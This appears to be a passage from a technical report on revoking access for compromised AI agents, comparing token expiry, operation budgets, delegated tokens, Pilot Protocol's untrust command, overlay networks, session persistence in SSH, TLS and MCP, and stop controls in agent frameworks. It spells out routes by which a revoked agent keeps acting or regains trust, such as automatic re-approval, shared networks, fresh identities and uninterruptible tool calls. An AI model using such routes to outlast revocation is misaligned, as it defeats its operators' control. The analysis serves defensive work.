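If B fails open, it accepts requests that it cannot check. Suppose the issuer revokes A's token at 10:40, and at 10:45 the attacker floods the issuer with traffic. B's queries go unanswered, so B accepts A's false prices. If the token is self-contained, B can still read its 11:00 expiry time, so the attack ends then. But some tokens are random strings that mean nothing without the issuer's records. A receiver that failed open with these would accept any string, unless it had stored an earlier answer about that string.

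The operator can set different rules for different actions. B might go on recording prices during an outage but place no order above $500, or it might rely on stored answers for two minutes and then refuse. Two minutes is long enough to outlast many brief failures. An attacker who can cause an outage also gets those two minutes, so the period should depend on what A could do in that time.

Outages also affect the person ordering the revocation. Lodderstedt and colleagues require a program that receives a "service unavailable" reply to assume that the token still exists, and they allow it to retry later. When revocations are pushed as events, Parakhin warns that if the issuer waits for every receiver to acknowledge a revocation, one offline machine can make the whole process hang or fail open. A machine that returns from maintenance should therefore fetch the revocations it missed before it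 accepts anything.

### A fixed number of operations

An operation budget limits how many times an agent can use a credential. The issuer might grant A a credential for 50 operations. Each price message uses one, and after the fiftieth A has to ask for another credential. The issuer refuses if it has revoked A in the meantime.

Suppose A has used k of its n operations when the issuer revokes its credential. A can complete at most n − k more, which is never more than n. A faster agent reaches the limit sooner but gets no more operations. Parakhin proves this bound for each credential separately, and South recommends operation-limited credentials because they make the possible damage predictable even if revocation arrives late.

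Parakhin's simulator keeps the count on the agent, but an attacker who controls the agent could stop counting, so B has to keep the count instead. If A uses the same credential at both B and C, each counts only the requests it receives, and A gets up to 100 operations from a budget of 50. B and C could share a counter, but then every operation would need a network request, which budgets are meant to avoid. It's simpler for the issuer to grant a separate credential for each receiver.

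Budgets have the same blind spot as expiry, since A can keep renewing its budget until someone tells the issuer about it.

A budget also doesn't limit the harm each action does, so a spending limit may help more where harm is mostly financial. In the travel example in *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents*, a user gives a coordinating agent $5,000 for a trip, and the coordinator passes $1,500 of it to a flight-booking agent. Such a limit caps the loss however few purchases the attacker needs, but someone still has to keep the running total.

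### Parakhin's comparison

Parakhin compares budgets with three other methods. He borrows the idea of tokens as cached copies from computer processors, where each core must stop using its copy of data once another core has changed the original.

In the table, v is the number of operations an agent attempts per simulated tick, and Δ is the number of ticks a revocation message takes to arrive. The last three columns give the average number of unauthorised operations over ten runs.

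| Method | Upper bound | Customer database | Banking | Anomaly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The credential expires | v × TTL | 6,000 | 29.9 | 2,950.8 |
| The issuer pushes the revocation | v × Δ | 500 | 14.9 | 108.0 |
| The agent checks at intervals | v × (Δ + check interval) | 2,400 | 35.3 | 10.8 |
| The credential has a budget of n | n | 50 | 32.3 | 16.0 |

The totals of 6,000 and 500 mentioned earlier come from the customer-database scenario, which has a 60-tick credential and a 5-tick delay. One agent synchronises sales records at 100 operations a tick, and the issuer revokes it at the start. The check interval is 23 ticks and the budget is 50.

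Parakhin emphasises that the budget allowed 120 times fewer unauthorised operations than expiry. It also required 120 times as many renewals. At 100 operations a tick, an agent uses up a budget of 50 twice per tick, whereas a 60-tick credential needs one renewal every 60 ticks. A credential that lasted half a tick would have given the same 50 unauthorised operations and the same renewal load. This holds at any constant speed, since multiplying the worst-case damage by the renewal rate always gives v:

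expiry: (v × TTL) × (1 / TTL) = v

budget: n × (v / n) = v

An action budget is more useful than an expiry time when an agent's speed changes or is unknown. If an agent that normally takes 10 actions a second jumps to 1,000, a 30-second token allows 30,000 actions instead of 300, while a budget of 300 still allows 300. But an attacker who takes one action a week could make a budget of 50 last nearly a year, so the credential also needs an expiry time.

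In the banking scenario, ten slower agents each act on about half the ticks, and the issuer revokes a chain of three delegations at tick 100. The results for the four methods are close, ranging from 14.9 to 35.3, and the budget does slightly worse than expiry. The timing of the revocation explains much of this. The credentials lasted 120 ticks, so they had only 20 left at that point. If the issuer had just renewed them, expiry could have taken six times as long. The budgets of 60 were also mostly used up by tick 100, since an agent acting on every second tick would have used about 50.

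In the anomaly scenario, the system automatically revokes an agent after it suddenly speeds up to 12 operations a tick and a monitoring program lowers its trust score. Parakhin reports that the budget did 184 times better than expiry. But he set the credential to last 3,000 ticks in a simulation of 300, so it could never expire, and a longer simulation would have made the ratio larger. With a 60-tick credential, expiry would have allowed at most 720 unauthorised operations, about 45 times the 16 that the budget allowed. The budget's figure was also partly luck, because the agent happened to have about 16 of its 100 operations left.

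Surprisingly, periodic checks beat pushed revocation, by 10.8 to 108.0. Parakhin explains that the pushed message took 10 ticks to spread, while the checking agents learned of the revocation after 1.9 ticks on average. But messages in this scenario are supposed to take 10 ticks, so an agent couldn't receive an answer in 1.9. The simulator seems to have applied the delay to pushed messages but not to checks. The customer-database figures may have a similar problem. The bound for periodic checks there should be 100 × (5 + 23) = 2,800, but Parakhin calculates it with a delay of 1 tick instead of 5, gets 2,400, and reports an exact match. These results are therefore weak evidence for ranking one method above the other.

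All 120 runs stayed within the stated bounds, but Parakhin chose the delays himself, so the simulation doesn't show how long a revocation takes at a real identity service. The simulated agents also stop when they learn that their credential is invalid, which a compromised agent would not do. The formulas still apply to real attacks if Δ is the time until B learns of the revocation and if B does the checking and counting.

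Renewals may add more overhead than the paper suggests. Parakhin puts the overhead at 2% for a budget of 50 operations, because one operation in 50 needs a renewal, and at 10% for a budget of 10. Those percentages include requests but not waiting time. In the customer-database scenario, the agent uses 50 operations in half a tick and a renewal takes a full tick, so an agent that waited for each renewal would work at a third of its normal speed. It could fetch the next budget early, but a compromised agent might then have nearly 100 operations left when the issuer revoked it.

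A small budget also makes honest agents depend heavily on the issuer. At 10 actions a second, a budget of 50 lasts five seconds, so an issuer outage longer than that stops every honest agent working at that speed. Parakhin concludes that agents faster than about ten operations a second should not hold credentials limited by time. His results support the milder recommendation of giving fast agents a budget as well as an expiry time, and choosing the budget's size with the issuer's reliability in mind.

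### Tokens that agents narrow and pass on

Budgets, queries and notices are all harder to use when agents can narrow tokens and pass them on without contacting the issuer. South names two such token formats, Macaroons and Biscuits.

Suppose the manufacturer's issuer gives purchasing agent P a token for orders of up to $5,000. P adds the restriction "copper only, up to $1,500" and passes the restricted token to agent Q. Q adds "today only" and passes it to agent R. When R places an order, the supplier's server verifies the issuer's original grant and both restrictions without contacting the issuer, P or Q. This is fast and works while the issuer is offline.

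Now the manufacturer discovers that P is compromised, and the issuer revokes P's token. The issuer has no record of the tokens that Q and R hold, so it can't list them or notify the servers that might accept them. R's token still passes every check the supplier makes. P could also have made a hundred more such tokens before anyone noticed and given them to agents unknown to the manufacturer.

As one remedy, *Crypto-bound identity-verified capability tokens for coordinating distributed AI agents* suggests that each token refer to the one it came from, so that the receiving service can check every link in the chain. The service would find that P's grant is no longer valid and refuse R, even if the issuer has no record of R. Revoking any token therefore also blocks every token derived from it. Checking takes longer as the chain grows. If each query takes 50 milliseconds and the service makes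 them one after another, five links add a quarter of a second to every request.

The same proposal offers two alternatives. Tokens could expire after about five minutes, which brings back the limits of expiry. Or the issuer could publish a cryptographic accumulator, a compact value that a service can use to check whether a token is still valid. Each token carries a proof that it belongs to the valid set, and the proof fails once the issuer removes the token. This cryptography is complex to manage, according to the proposal, which favours an online check because networks are available almost everywhere and the delay is usually acceptable.

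South recommends several partial measures. Shared Signals could notify services of a revocation in near real time. A newer protocol, OpenID Provider Commands, would let an identity provider order a service to end a particular user's session, with a command such as "Unauthorize". Both depend on the identity provider knowing which services to contact, and offline delegation doesn't provide that information. They would work well for services where a company has registered its agents, but much less well for a supplier that R has only just found.

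South's remaining measure is the operation budget, but offline delegation can multiply the number of operations allowed. If P has 50 operations and may pass on any permission no broader than its own, it can give ten agents 50 each. Each token complies with that rule, but together they allow 500 operations. The supplier can prevent this by counting every order against P's original token, which it sees at the start of the chain. That caps the total at 50 for this supplier, but another supplier keeps its own count and would allow 50 more.

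All of these problems shrink if agents ask the issuer for each narrower token instead of making their own. OAuth's Token Exchange standard supports this. The issuer then has a record of Q's and R's tokens and can revoke them along with P's. South notes that the exchange simplifies revocation but adds delay. The issuer also has to be running whenever one agent hands work to another, and if the agents belong to different companies, those companies have to agree on whose issuer to use.

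## Deleting the peer's key and closing the tunnel

The manufacturer can also act without an issuer. If B keeps its own list of the agents it accepts, B's operator can delete A from that list and close the tunnel between A and B.

B enforces its own decision to delete A's key, so an attacker can't delay the cutoff by flooding an issuer or blocking an event. The cutoff doesn't depend on B's clock, and B's operator never has to choose between failing open and failing closed. The manufacturer can cut A off even if the supplier hasn't noticed the attack or denies it. Because the deletion affects only one relationship, B's operator can act on fairly weak evidence without disrupting A's other customers.

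If A takes 10 harmful actions a second and B deletes its entry for A in a tenth of a second, A can take one more action, compared with up to 3,000 with a five-minute token. Deletion would have helped much less in the earlier example, where noticing the attack took most of the time. It would have stopped only about 30 of the 3,120 false prices, and C's operator would still have had to delete A separately.

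Vulture Labs' Pilot Protocol, the agent network with the central registry, relies on this method more explicitly than most. Each machine in the network runs a daemon, a background program that handles the agent's connections.

### How two agents come to trust each other

A's operator runs a command that names B and gives a reason, such as "daily copper prices". A's daemon sends B a request containing A's node ID (a number the registry assigns), A's public key, the reason, a timestamp and a signature. If A can't reach B directly, the registry relays the request. B's operator approves it from a list of pending requests. Each daemon then stores a record of the other agent, with its public key and the time of approval, and the registry records the two agents as a trust pair.

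Pilot Protocol's code documentation, *handshake* (2026), states that the signature covers only the word "handshake" and the two node IDs. The project's *Secure AI Agent Communication* contradicts this, stating that the signature covers the reason so that nobody can alter it afterwards. Teodor specifies the same text as the code documentation for relayed requests, so someone who controlled the relay could change the reason from "daily copper prices" to something else and leave the signature valid. Revocation notices use the same message format as requests, so the signature alone can't show which of the two A sent.

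For the tunnel, each daemon generates a separate temporary key pair, signs the public half with its identity key and sends it to the other. B's daemon checks the signature against the public key that the registry holds for A. Each daemon then combines its own temporary private key with the other's temporary public key. This gives both the same secret, from which they derive the session key. From then on, every packet from A carries A's node ID unencrypted, and B's daemon uses that ID to find the right session key and decrypt the packet.

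### Why B has to delete two things

B's daemon uses A's identity key only once, when it sets up the tunnel. After that, it needs only the session key to decrypt packets, so an operator who wants to cut A off has to remove both A's trust record and the session key.

Suppose B deletes only the trust record at 10:40, and A sends a false price over the existing tunnel at 10:45. Unless the software also checks the trust list for every packet, B's daemon looks up A's node ID, finds the session key, decrypts the packet and passes the price on. A could keep sending false prices, because Teodor requires a new session key only before a packet counter runs out, which would take more than 584,000 years at a million packets a second. Connections close after 120 seconds without activity, but an attacker can prevent that by sending something every minute.

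If B deletes only the session key, A's next packet fails because B can't decrypt it. But A is still on B's trust list, so the two daemons can set up another tunnel. Pilot's software is built to do this automatically. The documentation of its key-exchange code, *keyexchange* (2026), treats a missing or mismatched session key as a fault to repair. After five failed decryptions in a row, the daemon normally discards the session key and starts a new exchange. Once the new key is in place, the sender can re-encrypt and resend up to four recent messages that are less than five seconds old. This helps after a crash or restart, but after an incomplete revocation it would restore A's connection within seconds and might deliver some of the false prices that B had just refused.

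If B deletes both the session key and its record of A's key, A's old packets fail because B has no session key for them, and A can't open a new connection because B no longer has a record that entitles A to one.

### What the `untrust` command does

B's operator performs both deletions with one command, `pilotctl untrust`, followed by A's address. The developers claim that the command "atomically" deletes A's public key from local storage, closes the tunnel and notifies A. They say the lockout takes milliseconds, with no need to clear a cache or wait for a token to expire.

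The code documentation supports the two local steps. The revocation function removes the peer from the trusted set and calls another function that immediately discards the tunnel's session keys and any data waiting for retransmission. Both steps change data that B's own daemon holds, so a few milliseconds is plausible, but the developers don't publish a measurement. Pilot Protocol's general description of the network mentions 226 tests covering every layer of the software but gives no revocation times.

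"Atomically" is harder to defend. In programming, an atomic operation happens either completely or not at all. B can't guarantee that when one step is notifying A, which may be switched off or controlled by an attacker. Pilot Protocol's own manual, *Trust & Handshakes*, says that the daemon notifies the other agent only on a "best-effort basis". That is the right choice, since a revocation that needed A's cooperation would be useless against an attacker who controls A.

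The command also notifies the registry, a fourth step that the developers leave out of their list. Teodor's Internet-Draft stores trust pairs in the registry and says that revocation "immediately prevents further communication", but it doesn't describe any steps. If B has no connection to the registry, its daemon can still delete A locally, but the registry keeps listing the trust pair until it receives notice, and A can still ask it for B's network address. Even after receiving notice, the registry may not save the change immediately. *trust* (2026), the documentation of the registry's trust store, describes a short delay that groups several changes into one write to disk. If the registry crashed during that delay, it could restart with the old trust pair. Neither failure puts A back on B's own list.

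The order of the steps also matters, but the code documentation doesn't specify it. The notice goes to A's handshake port, normally through the tunnel that B is about to close. If B's daemon sends the notice first, it has to keep the tunnel open while the message goes out, and A can keep sending prices. If A doesn't answer, the daemon tries again after 1, 2, 4 and 8 seconds, so waiting for a reply could delay the closure by 15 seconds or more. An attacker could cause this delay deliberately by ignoring the handshake port.

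If the daemon closes the tunnel first, it needs a new one to deliver the notice, and B would then hold a new session key for the agent it had just cut off. The safest sequence is probably to delete the trust record and session key first, send the notice in the background, and then delete any session key created to send it.

Pilot Protocol's revocation command removes one peer from one daemon, so if A has 40 customers, 40 daemons have to delete it. Pilot Protocol's *Trust Model* calls revocation local, but it also says that when a compromised agent is revoked, the attacker loses "access to every peer simultaneously", which is plainly too strong. The developers' short script for revoking many peers at once helps a company remove 40 suspect agents from one machine, but it doesn't remove A from 40 other companies' machines.

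### Stopping the next tunnel

In Pilot, B can still recognise A after deleting A's public key, because B's daemon can fetch the key from the registry again. The key-exchange code caches peers' public keys and requests any missing ones from the registry. In effect, B deletes only its record that A has permission to connect.

It therefore matters where the daemon checks that permission. The key-exchange documentation gives four reasons for rejecting a signed exchange: a bad signature, a missing identity, disabled encryption and a malformed message. It doesn't mention a missing trust record, because an agent that B has never met may send its first trust request through a tunnel directly to B's handshake port. If B refused tunnels to every agent it didn't trust, it couldn't receive these requests.

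A revoked agent, A, can therefore probably set up a new tunnel to B. A is allowed to use that tunnel only to ask for trust, and B's daemon has to enforce this by checking the trust list when A tries to open a connection to another service. Pilot's code includes a function that checks whether B trusts a given agent, but the lockout works only where the code calls that function.

A datagram, which is a single message without a delivery guarantee, doesn't open a connection first, so a check that runs only when connections open would miss it. If A could send its prices as datagrams, B would need a separate check for them.

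Teodor's draft also has a compatibility rule that could undermine the deletion. If a peer doesn't respond to the key exchange, the daemons fall back to unencrypted packets, which need no session key. These packets don't prove who sent them, so an attacker could also pose as another agent that B still trusts. The draft requires encryption for anything that faces the internet, and the developers say elsewhere that every packet is encrypted. If B has its own identity key, the code also rejects an unsigned key exchange from any agent with a registered public key. These measures should close the gap, but they are worth testing. A simple way is to revoke a harmless agent, leave it running, and have it try every service on B with ordinary connections, datagrams and unencrypted packets.

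### What A sees if the notice is lost

B is already refusing A's traffic, so a lost notice doesn't prolong B's exposure. The loss mainly affects an honest A, which has to infer from B's silence that something has changed.

If A is sending prices, B stops acknowledging them. A's daemon resends each unacknowledged piece of data up to eight times before it closes the connection. Teodor sets the wait between attempts at no less than 200 milliseconds and no more than 10 seconds, using a standard internet method in which the wait doubles after each failure. On a fast connection, the total is

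0.2 + 0.4 + 0.8 + 1.6 + 3.2 + 6.4 + 10 + 10 + 10 = 42.6 seconds

The last 10 seconds are the wait after the eighth resend. On a very slow connection where every wait is at the 10-second limit, the total is 90 seconds.

If A is only listening, it has no data to resend. Its daemon sends a small probe every 30 seconds and closes the connection after 120 seconds without activity. A purchasing agent waiting for a supplier's reply could therefore wait two minutes before learning that the connection was lost.

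Even then, A can't tell a revocation from a network failure. Its daemon tries to reach B three times directly and three times through a relay, then reports an error. According to Pilot Protocol's documentation, if A looks B up by name, the command-line tool replies "hostname not found or no mutual trust" and suggests sending a new handshake request. An agent driven by a language model might well follow that suggestion, and B's operator could then receive a handshake request from the agent they had cut off a few minutes earlier.

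### Ways back in

The request would be harmless if a person reviewed it carefully. But revocation in Pilot gives A the same status as an unknown peer, and several kinds of unknown peer can connect without review.

The most serious case is when the two agents share a network. In Pilot, a network is a numbered group of agents, separate from the backbone to which every agent belongs. Suppose the supplier and the manufacturer both join a network for copper traders. Members can approve each other automatically because membership counts as a sign of trust. When B revokes A, the registry deletes their trust pair. But the registry's trust check also succeeds for any two agents that share a network other than the backbone, so it still reports that they trust each other. The same rule lets A look up B's network address, and B's daemon may approve A's next request without asking anyone.

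The revocation lasts only if an owner or administrator of the copper network removes A. B is an ordinary member, so it can't do this. It can only leave the network, which also ends its automatic trust with every honest trader there. Pilot's daemon refreshes its network memberships every five minutes by default, so B may not act on A's removal immediately. Restarting A doesn't end its membership, because the registry restores an agent's address and memberships when it returns with the same identity.

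An operator can also configure a daemon to approve every request. The code documentation recommends this for "friendly fleets", where one organisation controls all the agents. This setting makes `untrust` almost worthless against a compromised agent, which can send a new request immediately. According to Pilot Protocol, the project's public demonstration agent approves requests within seconds, so at that speed A could regain trust seconds after asking again.

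A revoked agent can also regain trust through mutual requests. If A and B independently ask to trust each other, both daemons approve without involving their operators. A compromised A can leave a request waiting at B indefinitely, and B could complete the pair by accident. For example, if B's purchasing software loses its source of copper prices, it could try to reconnect by sending A a handshake request, and A would be trusted again. Any automatic reconnection program at B should therefore check a list of revoked agents before contacting a peer.

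Pilot also has a built-in list of public agents whose requests the daemon accepts automatically. A private supplier's agent is unlikely to be on it. But if a listed agent were compromised, `untrust` would remove only B's existing record, and the agent's next request would succeed. The maintainers would have to remove the agent from the public list, which daemons download every hour, according to Pilot Protocol's *trustedagents* (2026). A daemon without internet access would keep using its built-in copy. Operators can avoid automatic acceptance by compiling the software without the list.

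Finally, A's attacker can create a fresh identity with a different key and node ID, so nothing B has stored connects it with A. If B approves requests automatically, the attacker doesn't need to persuade anyone. If B requires manual approval, the attacker has to persuade B's operator, perhaps by describing the new identity as a "replacement feed after maintenance". The operator should confirm such a request with the supplier through another channel, such as a phone call to a known number.

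Vulture Labs' *Pilot Blocklist* describes an add-on for keeping lists of unwanted agents. When an operator adds an agent to a list, the add-on looks up its node ID and runs `untrust`, then `reject`. The manual describes `reject` as a way to refuse a request and doesn't state that the refusal applies to later requests. Even a permanent ban on the node ID wouldn't stop an agent that returns under a new identity. Requiring a person's approval is slower, but it covers both later requests and new identities.

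Two other routes back don't depend on the approval rules. B keeps its trust records in a file on its own disk, so restoring the machine from a backup made before the revocation would also restore A's record. An attacker who controls the registry could also replace another agent's registered public key, which Teodor acknowledges would allow impersonation. If B relied on the registry's copy of the key, the attacker could return under the name of an agent B had never revoked. B would detect the change if it compared that copy with the key it stored at approval. B can delete a peer locally without the registry, but still depends on the registry to identify agents that ask to reconnect.

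### The cost of cutting off an honest agent

Suppose B's monitoring program flags a real jump in the copper price as an attack, and B's operator revokes A. The tunnel closes at once, which ends any file transfers it was carrying. To restore the tunnel, A has to send a new request and B's operator has to approve it. That might take five minutes if both operators are at their desks, or until Monday if the revocation happens on a Friday night.

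Mistaken deletions take more work to reverse as the number of peers grows. If 40 manufacturers delete A's key because of the same false alarm, A needs 40 new approvals. At five minutes each, the approvals take more than three hours in total, and the last company may not approve A for days. If an issuer had suspended A's credential by mistake, the issuer could restore it once for everyone.

The mutual-request rule can shorten this. If the operators of A and B agree by phone to send each other requests, their daemons will restore the trust pair without a separate approval. The automatic rules that make an honest mistake easy to repair also make a revocation easier to undo. I expect most operators who handle money or sensitive data would be better off with manual approval, even though repairs would be slower.

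B's operator can make the second approval safer by saving A's node ID and public key before deleting them. If the new request comes with the same key, it comes from the same identity as before. This check helps after a false alarm, but it proves very little after a real compromise because the attacker may still have the private key.

Deletion is also all-or-nothing. The developers note that Pilot controls which agents may communicate and leaves it to other software to control what they do. B can't use `untrust` to refuse A's prices while still accepting its delivery notices. If the evidence against A is weak and B urgently needs those notices, it may be better to have B's own application ignore the prices until someone has investigated.

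### WireGuard, Nebula and Tailscale

Other overlay networks, which build private connections on top of the ordinary internet, divide the work differently.

WireGuard is the simplest case. Flavio Copes' *Keys, handshakes, and peers*, a lesson from a programming course, explains that WireGuard has no usernames, certificates or accounts, and that "A peer is its key pair." B's list of public keys is therefore its list of permissions. Once an administrator removes A's key from the list, B has no entry for A's packets and can't complete a new handshake with A. The same command also deletes the session keys for that entry. WireGuard has no message to tell A that its key has been removed.

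Donenfeld's WireGuard design also has a safeguard that Pilot's draft lacks. A machine rejects packets encrypted under a session key more than three minutes old, so the two sides have to keep repeating the handshake. If a fault left A's session key in place after its identity key was deleted, the tunnel would still stop working within three minutes. WireGuard has no automatic approvals either, so A can return only if an administrator adds its key again. The drawback of WireGuard is that other software must update the lists on other machines.

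In Nebula, an authority run by the network's owner signs a certificate for each machine, and other machines accept it without keeping an entry for every peer. To cut A off, an operator adds the fingerprint of A's certificate, a short value that identifies it, to a blocklist in B's configuration. B then refuses the certificate even though it is validly signed and hasn't expired. A separate setting makes machines disconnect peers whose certificates become invalid in other ways, such as by expiring during a connection. Nebula doesn't distribute the blocklist, so the operator has to copy it to every machine. The authority also has to refuse A a new certificate, which would have a different fingerprint and get past the blocklist.

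Tailscale builds on WireGuard but manages the lists of accepted public keys centrally, through a coordination server. When an administrator removes A, the server sends every machine the new list, and each machine deletes A from its WireGuard configuration. The administrator acts once instead of updating 40 machines separately. But this brings back the delivery delay, and a machine that can't reach the server keeps using its previous list. The administrator can also remove A only from a network they control, so this suits a single company better than a group of independent ones.

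The table shows what happens when an operator uses each system to cut A off from B.

| System | What the operator removes | Where | Do open tunnels end? | Does A receive a notice? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot Protocol | A's trust record and session key, plus the registry's trust pair | B's daemon, and the registry if B can reach it | Yes, though A may be able to set up a new one to ask for trust again | Yes, if B can reach it |
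| WireGuard | A's public key and its session keys | B's own configuration | Yes | No |
| Nebula | Nothing; the operator adds A's certificate to a blocklist | The configuration of each machine | Yes, when the machine next checks the certificate | Yes, a message that the tunnel is closing |
| Tailscale | A's entry in the central list | The coordination server, then each machine | Yes, once B receives the new list | Not from B |

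## What survives the cut: open connections and work already handed on

In Pilot Protocol, deleting A's trust record has little effect while the tunnel's session key still works. Many other systems have a similar weakness because they check an agent's identity only when it connects.

### Checks when a connection opens

People and programs use SSH to log in to remote machines, run commands and copy files. Suppose A logs in to one of the manufacturer's servers at 10:05. *The Secure Shell (SSH) Authentication Protocol* (Ylonen and Lonvick, 2006) specifies how the server checks A's key. A signs a message that includes a value unique to this session. The server checks that it accepts A's public key and that the signature is correct, then reports success and starts the service A asked for. It may report success only once, and it should silently ignore any authentication request that arrives afterwards.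 In Debian's *svr-auth.c*, part of the source code of a working SSH server, the function that handles authentication requests ignores these later ones by returning immediately if the login is already complete.

The standard therefore doesn't have the server check its list of authorised keys again after login. If an operator deletes A's key at 10:40, A can't log in again, but the session from 10:05 continues. The software vendor Sysax warns that such a session lasts until it disconnects, and advises administrators to find and end any live sessions as a last step.

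Removing a key and finding open sessions takes more work as the number of machines grows. In Oracle's *Removing an SSH Public Key*, the procedure for one of its database services, an administrator edits the key lists of two user accounts on every machine. Eight machines require sixteen edits and eight searches for open sessions.

The order of the steps can matter too. Gigalixir, a web application host, says in its documentation that it synchronises SSH keys every minute and leaves existing connections open. It advises customers to remove the key and then restart the application, which closes all SSH connections to it, including those of honest users. A customer should probably wait a minute between the two steps, in case the old key still works when the application comes back.

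A connection can also outlast the certificate used to open it. Companies often connect their programs through a service mesh, a set of small proxies that encrypt the traffic between them. The proxies use mutual TLS, a version of the encryption behind most web traffic in which each side shows a certificate during the opening handshake. After that, session keys protect the traffic, and TLS doesn't require either side to check the certificate's expiry again. A one-hour certificate can therefore open a connection that lasts a week, unless the proxies close it. Some TLS servers also let a client resume an earlier session without showing its certificate again, so an operator who closes A's connection should also invalidate any saved session.

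A WebSocket, which lets two programs exchange messages over one long-lived connection, begins as an ordinary web request. That request can carry a token, but later messages don't unless the application adds one. gRPC, a common way for programs to call each other, sends the token at the start of each call. For short calls, this amounts to a check on every request. But a streaming call can deliver price updates all day, and the server may check the token only when the call begins.

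This weakens the case for short-lived credentials. If A opens a price stream at 10:05 with a five-minute token, A could still be sending prices at 16:00. The windows calculated earlier for expiring credentials apply only if B checks the token on every action or closes the connection when the token expires.

### Checks on every request

The Model Context Protocol (2025) specification has a stricter rule for agents that use outside tools. It requires clients to include their authorisation in every HTTP request, even within the same session, and servers to validate the tokens. Keeping a connection open therefore doesn't preserve a client's access, because the next request still needs a valid token.

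The 2026 revision removes sessions from the protocol. Each request now carries everything the server needs to interpret it, so any copy of the server can answer (Model Context Protocol, 2026). The change was mainly meant to make servers easier to run at scale, but it also affects revocation. Nwodo and Garg (2026), writing for the Agentic AI Foundation, point out that teams can no longer rely on connection state to carry context between requests. A server that checked an agent once and then trusted its session number has to be redesigned.

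A server that checks a token at every use, but verifies only the signature and expiry time, still accepts a revoked token until it expires. The price stream could continue much longer, until 16:00, because nobody checked the token again. An operator needs to know both how often the server checks the token and whether revoking it can change the result.

Model Context Protocol (MCP) makes authorisation optional, and its authorisation rules cover only connections over HTTP. When a client runs the server as a program on the same machine, the server takes its credentials from its environment instead. A server that reads those credentials only at start-up may keep using them until someone restarts it.

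The 2026 revision also keeps one long-lived stream, which a client can open to receive notifications. If the server checks the token only when the stream opens, a revoked agent can't call any tools but may still receive notifications about them. A client starts a long-running task and then polls the server for the result, so revoking the client's token stops the polling but not necessarily the task.

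### Closing, capping and re-checking

An operator can close a connection when revoking its credential, limit how long any connection may last, or recheck the credential while the connection is open. The table is for a case where 1,000 connections are open and B refuses new connections from A as soon as the revocation takes effect.

| Remedy | Longest time A can keep using its connection | Extra load in normal use | Transfers that break off |
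|---|---|---|---|
| Close on revocation | Until B receives the notice and acts on it | None | A's |
| Limit connections to 30 minutes | 30 minutes | 0.56 new connections a second | Any that take longer than 30 minutes |
| Check again every 30 seconds | 30 seconds | 33 checks a second | A's |

Closing connections on revocation is the fastest method if the notice arrives. B must also know which connections belong to A, so it has to record the credential behind each connection when that connection opens. This is harder when a proxy sits in front of B, because the proxy may combine requests from several agents into one connection. Closing that connection would also interrupt the honest agents, so the proxy has to reject A's requests individually.

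An age limit needs no notice and no record of who opened what. gRPC servers can set one, along with a grace period in which calls already in progress may finish. The limit works even if nobody at B remembers that the connection exists, which makes it a good backstop. But it adds to the credential's lifetime instead of replacing it. Suppose A's certificate expires at 11:00 and the issuer stops renewing it at 10:40. At 10:59 A opens a new connection to B, which has a 30-minute limit. The connection lasts until 11:29, 49 minutes after the decision. In general, with a credential lifetime T, an age limit L and a grace period g,

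longest window = T + L + g

With a one-hour certificate, a 30-minute limit on each connection and no grace period, a compromised agent can keep acting for up to 90 minutes, or 54,000 actions at 10 a second. If B instead closes each connection when the certificate that opened it expires, the maximum falls to one hour. Honest agents avoid most of the disruption by opening a replacement connection with their new certificate before the old one closes.

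Connection age limits also interrupt agents that have done nothing wrong. A file that takes 40 minutes to send will never arrive over connections limited to 30 minutes, unless the sender can resume where it stopped. If all 1,000 agents reconnect at once after an outage, their connections will reach the limit together half an hour later. Adding a small random amount to each limit spreads out the disconnections.

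Re-checking during the session doesn't interrupt honest transfers. Checking a list of revoked agents in B's own memory adds so little overhead that B can do it for every message. Asking the issuer adds much more, and B must again choose whether to fail open or fail closed when the issuer doesn't respond. WireGuard's three-minute limit on session keys has a similar effect to re-checking.

All three remedies can cut A off partway through a file transfer or an order. If A has sent nine parts of a ten-part price file, and B's software loads each part as it arrives, B's table now mixes new prices with old ones. B can avoid this by loading the file only after the last part arrives. An interrupted order is harder to handle, because if the agent loses its connection before the confirmation arrives, its owner doesn't know whether the order exists. Sending it again may buy the copper twice, but the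 supplier can recognise the repeat if each order has a unique number.

Waiting for a safe moment to cancel an agent reduces this damage but gives the agent more time to act. CloudWeGo's *Agent Cancel and TurnLoop Quick Start* describes an agent framework that lets a developer cancel an agent immediately or wait until the current call to the language model finishes. If the call doesn't finish in time, the framework cancels the agent anyway. The extra time is reasonable for a faulty agent with an honest owner, but an agent under an attacker's control shouldn't get it.

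### Work that no longer needs the connection

An agent often hands work to other systems, which can continue it after every connection to the agent has closed. A queue stores a message until another program collects it, and that program may never see the sender's token. A scheduled job usually runs under the scheduler's own account. Another agent that has accepted a subtask has its own credentials. If the first agent exchanged its token for a narrower one, the narrower token may outlive the original.

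*Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents*, by Genliang Zhu and Chu Wang, gives a counterexample showing that an acknowledged cancellation, a revoked token and an ended process are not enough to confirm a shutdown. The example is adapted here to the manufacturer. Purchasing agent P reserves ten tonnes of copper with a metals supplier, then queues a message asking a shared ordering program to confirm the reservation. At 10:40 the manufacturer discovers that P is compromised. It asks P's task to cancel and receives an acknowledgement, then revokes P's token and sees that P's process has ended. All three observations are accurate, but at 10:45 the ordering program collects the message and confirms the reservation, so the manufacturer has bought the copper.

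Each observation covers less than the operator needs to know. The acknowledgement shows only that the service accepted a request to cancel. Zhu and Wang note that cancellation is cooperative in both MCP and A2A, a protocol agents use to delegate tasks to each other, and that neither guarantees that the underlying work has stopped. Revoking the token does not affect a message the queue has already accepted, and ending P's process does not affect other machines.

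Switching off the ordering program would stop P's purchase, but it would also stop orders from any other departments that use it. Leaving the program running unchanged lets it act on P's authority after P has lost it. The manufacturer needs to stop only the work that depends on P's authority.

### Stop controls in agent frameworks

Late effects also occur inside a single program. Khan (2026), in *Stop Means Stop*, tested whether the stop controls in six open-source agent frameworks prevent further actions. The test programs were small and used no language model, so that only the framework was under test. In the cancellation test, a program started a tool, cancelled the run, and recorded whether the tool's action took effect after the framework had reported the cancellation. The timeout test used a deadline instead of a cancellation.

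| Framework | After cancellation | After a timeout |
|---|---|---|
| LangGraph | Late effect if the tool ran on a separate thread, none if it was asynchronous | Late effect |
| LlamaIndex Workflows | Late effect on a separate thread | No late effect |
| Microsoft Agent Framework | Late effect on a separate thread, none if asynchronous | Late effect |
| OpenAI Agents SDK | Late effect on a separate thread, none if asynchronous | No late effect; the framework refuses to set a timeout on tools it can't interrupt |
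| CrewAI | Late effect on a separate thread | The caller waits past the deadline and the action still takes effect |
| LangGraph.js | Late effect even if asynchronous | Late effect |

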